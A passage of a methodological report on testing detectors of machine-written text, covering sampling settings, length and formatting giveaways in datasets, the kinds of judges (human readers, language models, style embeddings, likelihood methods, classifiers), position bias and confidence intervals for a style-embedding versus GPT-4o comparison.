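| *T* = 2 | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| *T* = 1, top-*p* = 0.9 | 48% | 36% | 16% | 0% |

A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them very unlikely. Their combined probability is not negligible, and a high temperature raises it, so the model soon produces nonsense. Top-p sampling is one way to exclude these tokens.

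*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) compared 2,000 human texts with counterparts generated by one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under 37 different sampling settings. The detector Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.945 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.020 at 1.1.

An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the scores carried no information about who wrote the text. At 0.020, the scores are informative but reversed, since the detector rates almost every machine text as more human than almost every human one. Binoculars rates predictable text as more likely to be machine-written, and at a temperature of 1.1 the output was less predictable than human writing. A *repetition penalty*, which makes words less likely once the model has used them, had a similar effect, and even a mild one lowered the AUROC to 0.071.

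A human reader might have noticed that something was wrong. Dubois and colleagues also measured how many words each text ran before its vocabulary became repetitive. Human texts averaged 95 words, compared with 28 at a temperature of 0.5, 121 at 1.0 and 685 at 1.1. At still higher temperatures the model produced gibberish. So settings that fool a detector don't necessarily fool people. Other settings fool people but not detectors. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) reports that when GPT-2 drew only from a fixed number of the likeliest words, the text was easy for programs to detect but very hard for people.

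Temperature had much less effect on grammar. Milička and colleagues generated texts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and found no systematic difference in style, although one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was very close to human style at 1 and among the furthest from it at 0. Every English model's vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 as at 0. At 0, davinci-002 tended to get stuck repeating a sentence.

Results from a test that uses one sampling setting apply only to that setting. *RAID* (2024), a large benchmark for detectors, includes two versions for each prompt, one generated by always taking the most likely word and one sampled from the model's full probability distribution. It repeats both with a repetition penalty where the model offers one. Reinhart and colleagues used OpenAI's default settings for GPT-4o. That is sensible for studying what people normally get, but companies can change their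 defaults, so it's better to record the actual values.

### Matching the lengths

Models are bad at writing exactly 500 words. Dividing the word totals that Reinhart and colleagues published by the number of texts gives these averages:

| Writer of the continuation | All genres | Academic | Podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 494 | 491 | 484 |
| GPT-4o | 543 | 517 | 563 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 595 | 563 | 602 |
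| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 479 | 473 | 543 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 444 | 449 | 486 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 491 | 416 | 638 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 499 | 444 | 630 |

In a paired test against GPT-4o Mini, a judge could probably do well by choosing the shorter text. The Llama base models wrote far too much for podcasts and too little for academic papers, even though their overall averages are within 1% of the human one. The human chunks are all close to 500 words because the researchers cut them to that length, so a judge could treat any text that is much longer or shorter as machine-written. These length differences did little harm to the original study, which compared how often grammatical features occur per 1,000 words, but they become a problem when someone reuses the corpus to test a judge.

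The mismatch in AI Brown is larger. The human continuations have about 1,500 words. The models were instructed to write at least 5,000, but their averages ranged from about 630 words (GPT-4 at a temperature of 1) to 2,700 (Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0).

The simplest way to remove length differences is to cut both texts in a pair to the same number of words, but both must also end in the same way. Researchers often cap the number of tokens a model may write, and a text that hits the cap stops mid-sentence, whereas every human chunk in HAP-E ends with a complete sentence. Unless the researcher deletes the unfinished sentence, a judge could learn to identify the machine text by its last character. Even careful trimming may leave a usable difference in length. The PAN organisers found that a rule based only on length still got about 60% of pairs right.

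Discarding texts is riskier. *HACo-Det* (2025) describes a dataset that excludes any machine text shorter than the human original, to remove outputs that hadn't followed the instructions. Without further trimming, the longer text in every pair would be the machine's. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) describes a Korean benchmark whose makers dropped texts at random until the two classes had similar length distributions. This left unequal numbers of human and machine texts, so always guessing the larger class scores above 50%. Dropping whole pairs would have kept the classes equal in size.

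### Giveaways in the wording and formatting

Some giveaways are obvious from reading the data. The instruction-tuned Llama models sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text", so the smaller one used the word "continuation" at 52 times the human rate. Milička and colleagues found similar openings ("Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style") and removed them, along with refusals, from the cleaned version of AI Brown. They also published the raw version, since someone studying how chatbots behave may want the removed text, even though a judge should not see it.

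Other giveaways are in the human text. Podcast transcripts contain the mistakes of transcription software, like "your ex" for "UX", and some of the HAP-E scripts went through optical character recognition, which misreads letters. A model may copy such errors from the prompt or correct them. Reinhart and colleagues also built a sister corpus from a well-known collection of American English, whose publisher deletes ten words out of every 200 for copyright reasons, so the human continuations have gaps at regular intervals. They made HAP-E as well because of these gaps. HACo-Det reports web-page code in some of its human texts and readers' comments at the end of some stories.

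Cleaning the texts can create new giveaways. In a collection of social media posts about disasters, 10.8% of the machine texts and none of the human ones contained a retweet marker with no user name after it. *CrisisFake* (2026) traces this to the cleaning, which had deleted user names that occurred only in the machine texts but left the markers. A detector had reached an AUROC of 0.817 on these posts, and it's unclear how much of that came from recognising machine writing.

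The most extreme case may be a set of abstracts from arXiv, a site where scientists post papers. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that the human abstracts still had the line breaks of the original files, roughly every 76 characters, while the machine abstracts were usually one unbroken block. In two widely used benchmarks, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine ones, so checking for a double space is enough to classify that data with 99% accuracy. These abstracts are not continuations, because the models wrote them from titles, but the same formatting differences can appear whenever human text comes from files and machine text comes straight from a model.

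### Checking for giveaways

These problems are common. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) reviewed datasets from competitions and research papers, and each dataset failed at least one of the paper's quality tests.

A good first check is to build a judge that uses only surface features of the text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave a simple statistical classifier 27 such features, including text length, word length and the frequency of commas, digits and line breaks. They also tested length alone and formatting alone. *SV-Detect* (2026) uses a similar baseline with a longer list that includes curly quotation marks, spaces before full stops, bold type and leftover phrases from refusals. If such a judge does nearly as well as the main judge, the main judge may be using the same clues.

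The second check is to *normalise* the texts, which means putting both classes into the same format, with single spaces, no line breaks, straight quotation marks and plain hyphens. The researcher then runs both judges again. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report macro-F1, which is usually close to accuracy when the classes are equal. On one set of arXiv abstracts, normalising cut the score of the classifier that didn't see the words from 0.997 to 0.729. A judge that saw the words but ignored the spacing scored 0.880 on the same texts.

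On some other datasets, normalising changed almost nothing. In a collection of computer science abstracts, formatting alone was nearly useless (AUROC 0.547), yet the 27 features together still scored 0.94, mainly because the models used words of a different average length from the human authors. That is a real difference in style, so a high score on this check doesn't prove that there is a giveaway. The researcher still has to find out which feature is responsible and where it came from.

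A third check shows whether a particular judge depends on formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy took machine-written abstracts that a public detector had correctly flagged and gave them the line breaks and spacing of human ones, without changing a word. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the usual machine style. On the arXiv data, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of the detector's correct decisions, beyond the control's effect. Another detector, RADAR, was much less sensitive to formatting.

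A detector trained on such data can fail on text that lacks the formatting difference. A model trained on the raw arXiv abstracts scored at least 0.995 on similar abstracts but 0.333 on four collections without the difference, the same score a judge would get by always giving the same answer. Training on normalised data raised the average on those four collections to 0.652.

Whether to remove all formatting from the continuations is debatable. Zhang and colleagues argue that habits such as bold type and long dashes are a trace of how a model was trained and deployed, and their formatting-only classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.983 over 17 models. An editor who receives text pasted straight from a chatbot has good reason to use such traces. But anyone can remove them in seconds, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and they reveal little about whether the prose reads like a person's.

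Flaws in the data may also account for some of the 0.983. One of the four data sources is a set of Reddit answers from the HC3 collection. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) left those answers out because errors from the original web scraping made the human texts trivial to identify. When Zhang and colleagues removed all whitespace, the average fell to 0.889. It is probably best to report results both with and without formatting.

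### Comparing human text with itself

A fair comparison of styles allows for how far the human continuation departs from its own prompt. HAP-E provides the figures, here as rates per 1,000 words:

| Feature | Human prompt | Human continuation | GPT-4o continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Nouns formed from other words, such as "development" | 14.6 | 14.6 | 31.2 |
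| Past-tense verbs | 37.5 | 41.9 | 34.8 |
| Other nouns | 255 | 241 | 248 |

The first two rows are strong evidence of a machine style, since the human rate is the same in the prompt and the continuation, and GPT-4o's is far above it. The evidence from the past tense is less clear. GPT-4o's rate is 7.1 below the human continuation's, but the human prompt's is already 4.4 below it. Much of the gap may exist because GPT-4o was given only the prompt and kept to the style of an opening, while the human author moved on to telling the story. For other nouns, GPT-4o's rate falls between the two human rates.

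Milička and colleagues built this comparison into their benchmark. For each of their scales of style, they calculate:

*b* = average of (human continuation − machine continuation) / standard error of (human continuation − human prompt)

The standard error here measures how precisely the data determine the average difference between the two human parts. A *b* near zero means that the model's average is close to the human one. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a large *b* can describe a fairly ordinary change in any single text. With 500 texts, for example, a *b* of about 22 corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation in the human difference.

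The second parts of the human texts were noticeably more informational than the first, by an average of 1.5 points on the scale from involved, conversational writing to informational writing. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best overall in English, with a total shift about as large as the one between the two human parts.

The same control works for a judge that scores single texts. A researcher can run the judge on both the human prompts and the human continuations and compare the false positive rates. If the same people wrote both, and the judge flags 2% of the prompts but 10% of the continuations, the difference is probably due to where the text falls in the document or how it was cut.

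## Choosing the judge and what it is allowed to see

The judge is usually a human reader, a language model that answers a direct question, a style embedding, a likelihood method or a trained classifier. Some judges can assess a text on its own and others need the prompt, and this limits the questions each can be used to answer.

### Human readers

Readers can use anything they notice, including word choice, factual mistakes and whether a story develops. How well they distinguish human from LLM-generated continuations depends heavily on who they are.

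Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. These were whole articles, so readers had no prompt to compare them with. They judged one article at a time, in batches of 60, and explained each decision in a paragraph, without being told which answers were right.

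Four readers who didn't use language models for writing judged the first batch. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 52%, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. On the same batch, five readers who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the machine articles and 3% of the human ones.

Those five went on to judge all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Individually, they averaged about 91% accuracy. One caught only five of the 30 articles by o1-pro, and none of another 30 that o1-pro wrote under instructions meant to help them evade detection. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. The vote was much more accurate because the five rarely made the same mistake.

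Russell and colleagues noticed the first of these readers because of a nearly perfect score on the first batch, then recruited four more with similar habits. The first-batch results therefore slightly overstate the readers' accuracy, but the other 240 articles were new to all five. A group this small shows what skilled readers can achieve, but is weaker evidence about frequent ChatGPT users in general.

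The skilled readers looked for words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", for formulaic sentences and for vaguely optimistic endings. The others tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines, although people make more.

Studies of ordinary readers mostly find accuracy near chance. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people, who moved a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". Average ratings of human and machine text differed by 0.04 standard deviations, equivalent to 51% accuracy on single texts under the earlier conversion rule. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison depends on few human texts, and the generators were older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. *Is it Cake or is it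 AI?* (2026) reviews reader studies, including one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

Readers may also confuse falsehood with machine authorship. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants identified 58.6% of the fake machine-written news as machine-written, but only 44.6% of the truthful machine-written news.

Reader test sessions should be short, because Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30.

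### A language model asked directly

A researcher can also give a language model the texts and ask which one a person wrote. If the model has to answer with one letter, its decision depends on the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. If it writes out its reasoning first, it predicts the verdict from that reasoning as well as the original message.

The wording of the request affects the judge's verdicts. Abbas told GPT-4o that one continuation was by the original author and the other by a language model "instructed to continue T1 in the same style", where T1 is the prompt. Desai and colleagues required the judge to list observations with quotations before giving its verdict. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by more than ten points on one task, recognising that a person had supplied the ideas behind machine-written prose. Russell and colleagues got the opposite result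 with GPT-4o. Asking for reasoning first worked much like raising the threshold, cutting the share of machine articles it flagged from 71% to 42% and its FPR from 6.7% to 2%.

A language model judge can use content as well as style. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. This argument can mislead, because a person may write a text in 2019 and have a model rewrite it in 2026. On human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, Opus 5.5 correctly identified who wrote the prose 35% of the time when it relied on a date this way, compared with 80% when it did not. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, so the dates probably rarely decided the outcome.

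Accuracy has improved quickly. *READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave five models single texts from a balanced test set. Gemini 3 Pro was right 73% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 71%, GPT-5.2 66%, DeepSeek V3.2 60% and Qwen3-Max 53%. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues measured 55% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 recognised all the fully human texts and 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones, but its average also includes human texts polished by a model, on which it scored 81%.

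GPT-5.2 scored 66% in one study and 75% in the other, which suggests that accuracy is not a fixed property of a model. The two studies used different texts and different requests. Some of Su and colleagues' texts were only a few sentences long, such as a five-sentence human story about a holiday in Florida that GPT-5.2 attributed to AI. The documents in the other study averaged 751 words.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

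A language model has no record of what it wrote in other conversations unless the surrounding software supplies one. Without that record, it can recognise its own text only by features of the text itself.

In 2025, Bai and colleagues found almost no such ability. The ten models they tested averaged 82% accuracy on 100-word texts and 72% on 500-word texts, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%. Some of the failures may reflect reluctance to claim authorship. GPT-5 justified one "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". When the models had to pick the author from a list of the ten, their accuracy was about 10%, which is chance. On the longer texts, 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model. But telling one model's text from that of nine others is harder than telling a model's text from a person's.

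Whether the judge sees one text or a pair also affects the result. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from earlier findings that models can pick their own text out of a pair but fail when they see one text alone. On single texts, the three small models it tested averaged 39%, 49% and 49%. The researchers then used labelled examples to find patterns in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, and corrected the answers using those patterns. The averages rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. The activations therefore contain information about authorship that the answers don't reflect. But this procedure is close to training a classifier, so it doesn't show that the models could have used the information unaided.

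*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports much better recognition by a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In a test with about 30 one-sentence news summaries of each kind, the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries and a probability near zero that it had written the human ones. It also gave a high probability that it had written its base model's summaries, so it may have recognised a familiar kind of text more than its own work.

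*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) suggests a possible mechanism. Five instruction-tuned models each read responses that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Each model predicted the next word more confidently in its own responses than in any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, and the effect was essentially absent in instruction-tuned models with about two billion parameters. However, models relied on a different internal process when explicitly reporting whether someone else had written part of their response, so more confident predictions don't guarantee a correct report.

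A judge may do better on its own text even when it is asked only whether a text was written by a human or a machine. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on text from all six. GPT-4o had an F1 score (an alternative to accuracy) of 71 on its own text and an average of 64 on text from the other five. Five of the six models did best on their own text.

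The newest models recognise a company's style much better than their own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the correct company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Yet Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Desai and colleagues found that success depended on how long a model had been public, which makes sense if a judge learns a model's style partly from examples in the judge's training data.

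A judge that does well may also be responding to the quality of the continuations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models asked to identify their own answer picked the one they rated best. Testing a judge on several generators, including some from other companies, makes it easier to tell these explanations apart.

### Asking twice with the order swapped

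When a language model compares two texts, its answer can depend on which text comes first. Suppose a judge answers 40% of pairs correctly in either order and picks the first text for the rest. If the order is random, the first text is right half the time, so the judge's accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 70%. A second judge with no position preference, but a 70% chance of being right on each attempt independently of its other attempts, has the same expected accuracy on a single run.

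Showing each judge every pair again with the order swapped tests whether its answers are consistent. An answer is inconsistent if the judge gives the same letter both times, because that letter now refers to the other text.

| Judge | Right both times | Wrong both times | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 40%, otherwise says "A" | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Independently right 70% of the time | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% |

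Accuracy over both runs is the first column plus half the last, which is still 70% for each judge. But the first judge is always right when it is consistent, while the second is right in only 49 of its 58 consistent cases, or 84%. When the first judge is inconsistent, it always answers "A" in both runs, whereas the second answers "A" in both runs and "B" in both runs equally often.

Independent errors can make at most half of a judge's answers inconsistent, so an inconsistency rate clearly above 50% points to a position preference. A low rate doesn't establish that a judge is good, because a judge that always gets the same 30% of pairs wrong in both orders would have 70% accuracy and no inconsistent answers.

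Language models often favor a text because of its position when they judge quality, a task that researchers have studied more than judging authorship. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the two answers in each of 1,120 pairs led to inconsistent judgments for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% with Llama 3 8B. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports inconsistency rates from 24% to 53% for four judges that had to choose between two summaries. Length may make the problem worse, since *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found a rate of 79% for GPT-4o mini on one collection of long texts.

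A judge can also prefer the second text. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second text in both orders for 794 pairs and the first text in both orders for one pair. Better models tend to have weaker preferences. When judges saw pairs in both orders in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the share of "A" answers differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B.

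*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found the inconsistency mostly in pairs whose texts were close in quality. If authorship judgments follow the same pattern, position will matter more as generators improve and the two continuations become harder to tell apart.

Shuffling the order once, as Abbas did, prevents a position preference from systematically raising or lowering accuracy, but it doesn't show how many answers depended on position. Asking about each pair twice, once in each order, does show this. If the model reports probabilities, averaging them can also recover a usable answer when the two answers conflict. For example, if a judge gives the human text a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average of 0.65 favours the human text. With human readers, it is better to give the two orders to different people, since someone who sees a pair twice may remember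 their first answer.

### Style embeddings

A style embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a program called an encoder produces to represent how a text is written. Abbas used an encoder trained on sets of three Reddit posts. Two were by the same person in different conversations, and the third was by someone else in the same conversation as one of the first two. Training pushed the encoder to give more similar vectors to the two posts by the same person than to the two from the same conversation, so that the vectors would depend more on style than on topic.

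The judge computes vectors for the prompt and both continuations, and then measures how closely each continuation's vector points in the same direction as the prompt's. This is the cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The judge calls A human if cos(prompt, A) > cos(prompt, B); otherwise it calls B human.

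Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the prompt is (0.8, 0.6), continuation A is (0.6, 0.8) and continuation B is (1, 0), all with length 1. A's similarity to the prompt is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and B's is 0.80, so the judge picks A.

This rule measures which continuation is more like the opening. That helps identify the author only if authors stay closer to their own openings than the generator does. An author may move away from the opening's style, for example by switching from description to dialogue. A generator instructed to keep the same style may stay closer to it, as GPT-4o did with past-tense verbs in HAP-E.

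An embedding judge also can't classify a single text, because it has nothing to compare the text with. Comparing two halves of a suspect story wouldn't expose a machine that wrote the whole story, because both halves would have the same machine style and their similarity would be high.

### Likelihood methods

Likelihood methods use a language model, called the *scoring model*, to measure how predictable a text is. The scoring model can be different from the generator, but it must provide probabilities for individual tokens, which many chatbots don't.

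The basic measure is *perplexity*. For a text with *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *p* is the probability that the scoring model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all tokens. In the textbook example, "So long and thanks for" continues with "all" (0.44) and then "the" (0.77). The perplexity of those two words is 1/√(0.44 × 0.77), or 1.7. If the second word is "your" (0.17) instead, the perplexity is 3.7. A perplexity of 3.7 means the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 3.7 equally likely options.

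Machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text, so a simple judge could flag every text below a threshold. But an unusual subject also raises perplexity. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, cite an example from the developers of Binoculars, the prompt "Write about a capybara astronomer". A machine's answer will contain many unlikely words, so a judge that isn't given the prompt may classify it as human.

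Binoculars corrects for this by dividing by how much surprise is normal at each point in the text. It uses two closely related models, *M*₁ and *M*₂, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 7B:

Binoculars score = log perplexity of the text under *M*₁ / log cross-perplexity of *M*₁ and *M*₂

The log cross-perplexity is −(1/*N*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *M*₁(*j*) × log *M*₂(*j*), where *j* runs over every possible token at position *i*. It is the average surprise, measured by *M*₂, if *M*₁ chose the tokens.

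Suppose both models give the textbook's probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for". The expected surprise is then 1.21. If the text continues with "all", the actual surprise is −log 0.44 = 0.82, and the ratio is 0.68. If it continues with "that" (0.08), the ratio is 2.53/1.21, or 2.1. Binoculars calculates this ratio over the whole text, and a low ratio indicates a machine. For the other scores in this report, a high value indicates a machine, so a researcher must reverse the ratio's sign before calculating AUROC.

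Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison by subtraction. At each position it draws alternative tokens from a model, keeping the original text before that position. It then computes:

Curvature = (log-probability of the text − average log-probability of the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) reports that the result is typically around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text. If the scoring model had generated the text itself, sampling at a temperature of 1 with the same context, the expected result would also be 0, because the text would be just another sample. The method therefore depends on machine text being more predictable than text sampled this way from the scoring model. This is consistent with the reversal of Binoculars' scores at higher temperatures.

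On the test set of Su and colleagues, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both reached 72% accuracy with the best single threshold. Choosing the best threshold for each genre raised this to about 85%. Both figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the correct answers to set the thresholds. The gap between the two figures suggests that neither method fully removes the effect of genre.

### Trained classifiers

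A trained classifier learns the difference between human and machine text from labelled examples. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns each text into a vector and a final layer converts the vector into a probability that a machine wrote the text. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its error, usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives an error of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training.

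A trained classifier can use any feature that helps on its training data, including giveaways, and can be very accurate on similar data. Su and colleagues trained a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters to write a short justification and then a verdict. The model scored 95% on the test where Gemini 3 Pro scored 73%, but it had been trained on nearly 97,000 texts collected in the same way as the test texts, while Gemini had only been prompted.

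Zeng and colleagues argue that the usual design has trouble with unfamiliar human writing because human writing is so varied. In one collection, the average distance between the vectors of two human texts was 0.47, compared with 0.30 for two machine texts. In another, which included deliberately altered texts, human texts were further from each other (0.87) than from machine texts (0.79). A classifier trained on a limited sample of human writers may therefore draw its boundary in the wrong place for other writers.

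An alternative is to learn only what machine text looks like. One version trains the encoder to place machine texts near a central point and labels anything far from that point human. This version reached an AUROC of 0.983 on one dataset. The approach avoids the need for a representative sample of all human writing, but text from a new generator with an unfamiliar style could also be far from the centre and be labelled human.

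### Whether to show the prompt

In a continuation test, the researcher can choose whether the judge sees the prompt or only the continuation. This choice doesn't arise with whole documents.

| Judge | What it can use without the prompt | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | Style and content | Whether the text follows from the opening |
| Language model | Style and content | The same, and sometimes a cue to recall the original |
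| Style embeddings | Nothing, since the rule needs the prompt | The comparison that decides the answer |
| Likelihood method | How predictable the text is by itself | How predictable it is after the opening |
| Trained classifier | Features it learned from examples | Something useful only if its training examples included prompts |

For a likelihood method, the difference is in the condition after the vertical bar. Let *c* be the prompt:

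Continuation alone: (1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Continuation given the prompt: (1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Both average over the continuation's tokens only, so the prompt affects the predictions but its words aren't scored. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all the" have a perplexity of 1.7. At the start of a text, the same two words might have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.2, for a perplexity of 71. Over 500 words, the gap between perplexity with and without the prompt will usually be much smaller, because the subject soon becomes clear from the continuation itself.

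The second formula is closer to what the generator computed, though an instruction-tuned generator also received an instruction. Researchers have often tested likelihood detectors on continuations. *DetectGPT* (2023), the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, generated most of its machine texts by prompting models with the first 30 tokens of real texts.

Taguchi and colleagues measured the effect of the missing context with 200 human texts and 200 summaries by Llama 2 7B Chat. When the scoring model's input contained only the texts, average log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Including the generator's prompt raised it to 0.998. The same change raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.819 to 0.958 and Binoculars' from 0.877 to 0.999.

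These gains are probably much too large, because only the machine texts were given context. Each summary followed the article it summarised, which made its words easy to predict. In a continuation test, both texts can follow the same prompt. The human continuation then also becomes more predictable, because it repeats names and subjects from the opening, so seeing the prompt should help the judge less.

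A guess can replace some of the missing context. In *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026), adding a generic opening in the style of an AI assistant made machine text more predictable and had a much weaker effect on human text. This method doesn't need the real prompt, so an editor with a single story could use it.

A researcher who wants to estimate how well a judge would serve that editor should withhold the prompt, because the editor has no opening known to be human. The judge should see the prompt if the researcher wants to test whether a generator can continue a passage convincingly, since a continuation can read well on its own and still contradict what came before. Running the test both ways shows how much the judge's accuracy depends on the fit between the prompt and the continuation.

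## Reading a reported result: style embeddings against GPT-4o on 1,200 pairs

The podcast pair about dancers and digital art comes from a test in which Abbas compared a style embedding with GPT-4o, reporting accuracy as the main result. The embeddings were more accurate on text by GPT-4o, with 81.5% against 67.7%, and slightly less accurate on text by Llama, with 80.5% against 84.7%. The results by genre are much less even.

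Abbas drew 600 texts at random from HAP-E, 100 from each of its six genres. Each text came with a prompt, the human continuation, and one continuation each by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B Instruct. Pairing each human continuation with each of the two model continuations gave 1,200 pairs, and both judges answered all of them. Abbas expected the GPT-4o judge to at least match the embeddings, reasoning that a language model might have some internal representation of its own way of writing.

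| Genre | GPT-4o text: embeddings | GPT-4o text: GPT-4o judge | Llama text: embeddings | Llama text: GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% | 67% | 100% |
| Academic | 55% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| TV and film | 95% | 68% | 88% | 91% |
| News | 84% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% | 85% | 95% |
| Spoken | 100% | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| All six | 81.5% | 67.7% | 80.5% | 84.7% |

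### Averaging over genres

The embeddings' lead of 13.8 points on GPT-4o text depends mostly on the podcasts. Without the podcasts, the embeddings score 77.8% and the judge 74.6%, a lead of 3.2 points. Leaving out fiction instead increases the lead to 21.8 points. On Llama text, removing the podcasts increases the judge's lead from 4.2 points to 15.0.

Each of these averages is correct for a particular mix of texts, and Abbas chose a mix with equal numbers from six genres when designing the test. For someone who reads equal amounts of fiction and academic papers, the embeddings would average 62.5% on GPT-4o text and the judge 84.5%, which reverses the overall ranking.

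It's also unclear how well the overall gap would generalise to a seventh genre. On GPT-4o text, the gap between the embeddings and the judge ranges from 67 points in the embeddings' favour to 26 in the judge's. If we treat the six genres as a random sample of all genres, the average gap of 13.8 points has a standard error of 13.7. This is only a rough guide because the genres weren't chosen at random, but it suggests that the result is very weak evidence about which would do better on, say, cover letters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue for analysing each part of a mixed test separately, because results from different kinds of task can't be treated as samples from one population.

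### The margin of error with 100 pairs

Analysing each genre separately leaves only 100 pairs per result. If a judge has the same chance of being right on every pair, and the pairs are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* pairs is:

Standard error = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

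The standard error of the judge's 33% accuracy on podcasts is √(0.33 × 0.67/100), or 4.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 24% to 42%. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true accuracy.

This simple interval breaks down at the extremes. The embeddings were right on all 100 podcast pairs, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. But a judge with a true accuracy of 97% would still get 100 out of 100 about one time in 20. The simple interval is also slightly too narrow in general. In simulated tests with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that it captured the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

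(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

These are the Wilson intervals for some of the results on GPT-4o text:

| Result | Correct out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, spoken | 100 | 96% to 100% |
| Judge, fiction | 96 | 90% to 98% |
| Embeddings, news | 84 | 76% to 90% |
| Judge, academic | 73 | 64% to 81% |
| Embeddings, academic | 55 | 45% to 64% |
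| Judge, spoken | 33 | 25% to 43% |

The embeddings' 55% accuracy on academic prose is consistent with guessing, but also with a true accuracy of 60%, so it doesn't show that the embeddings are useless there. Abbas lists having only 100 texts per genre as a limitation. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many pairs.

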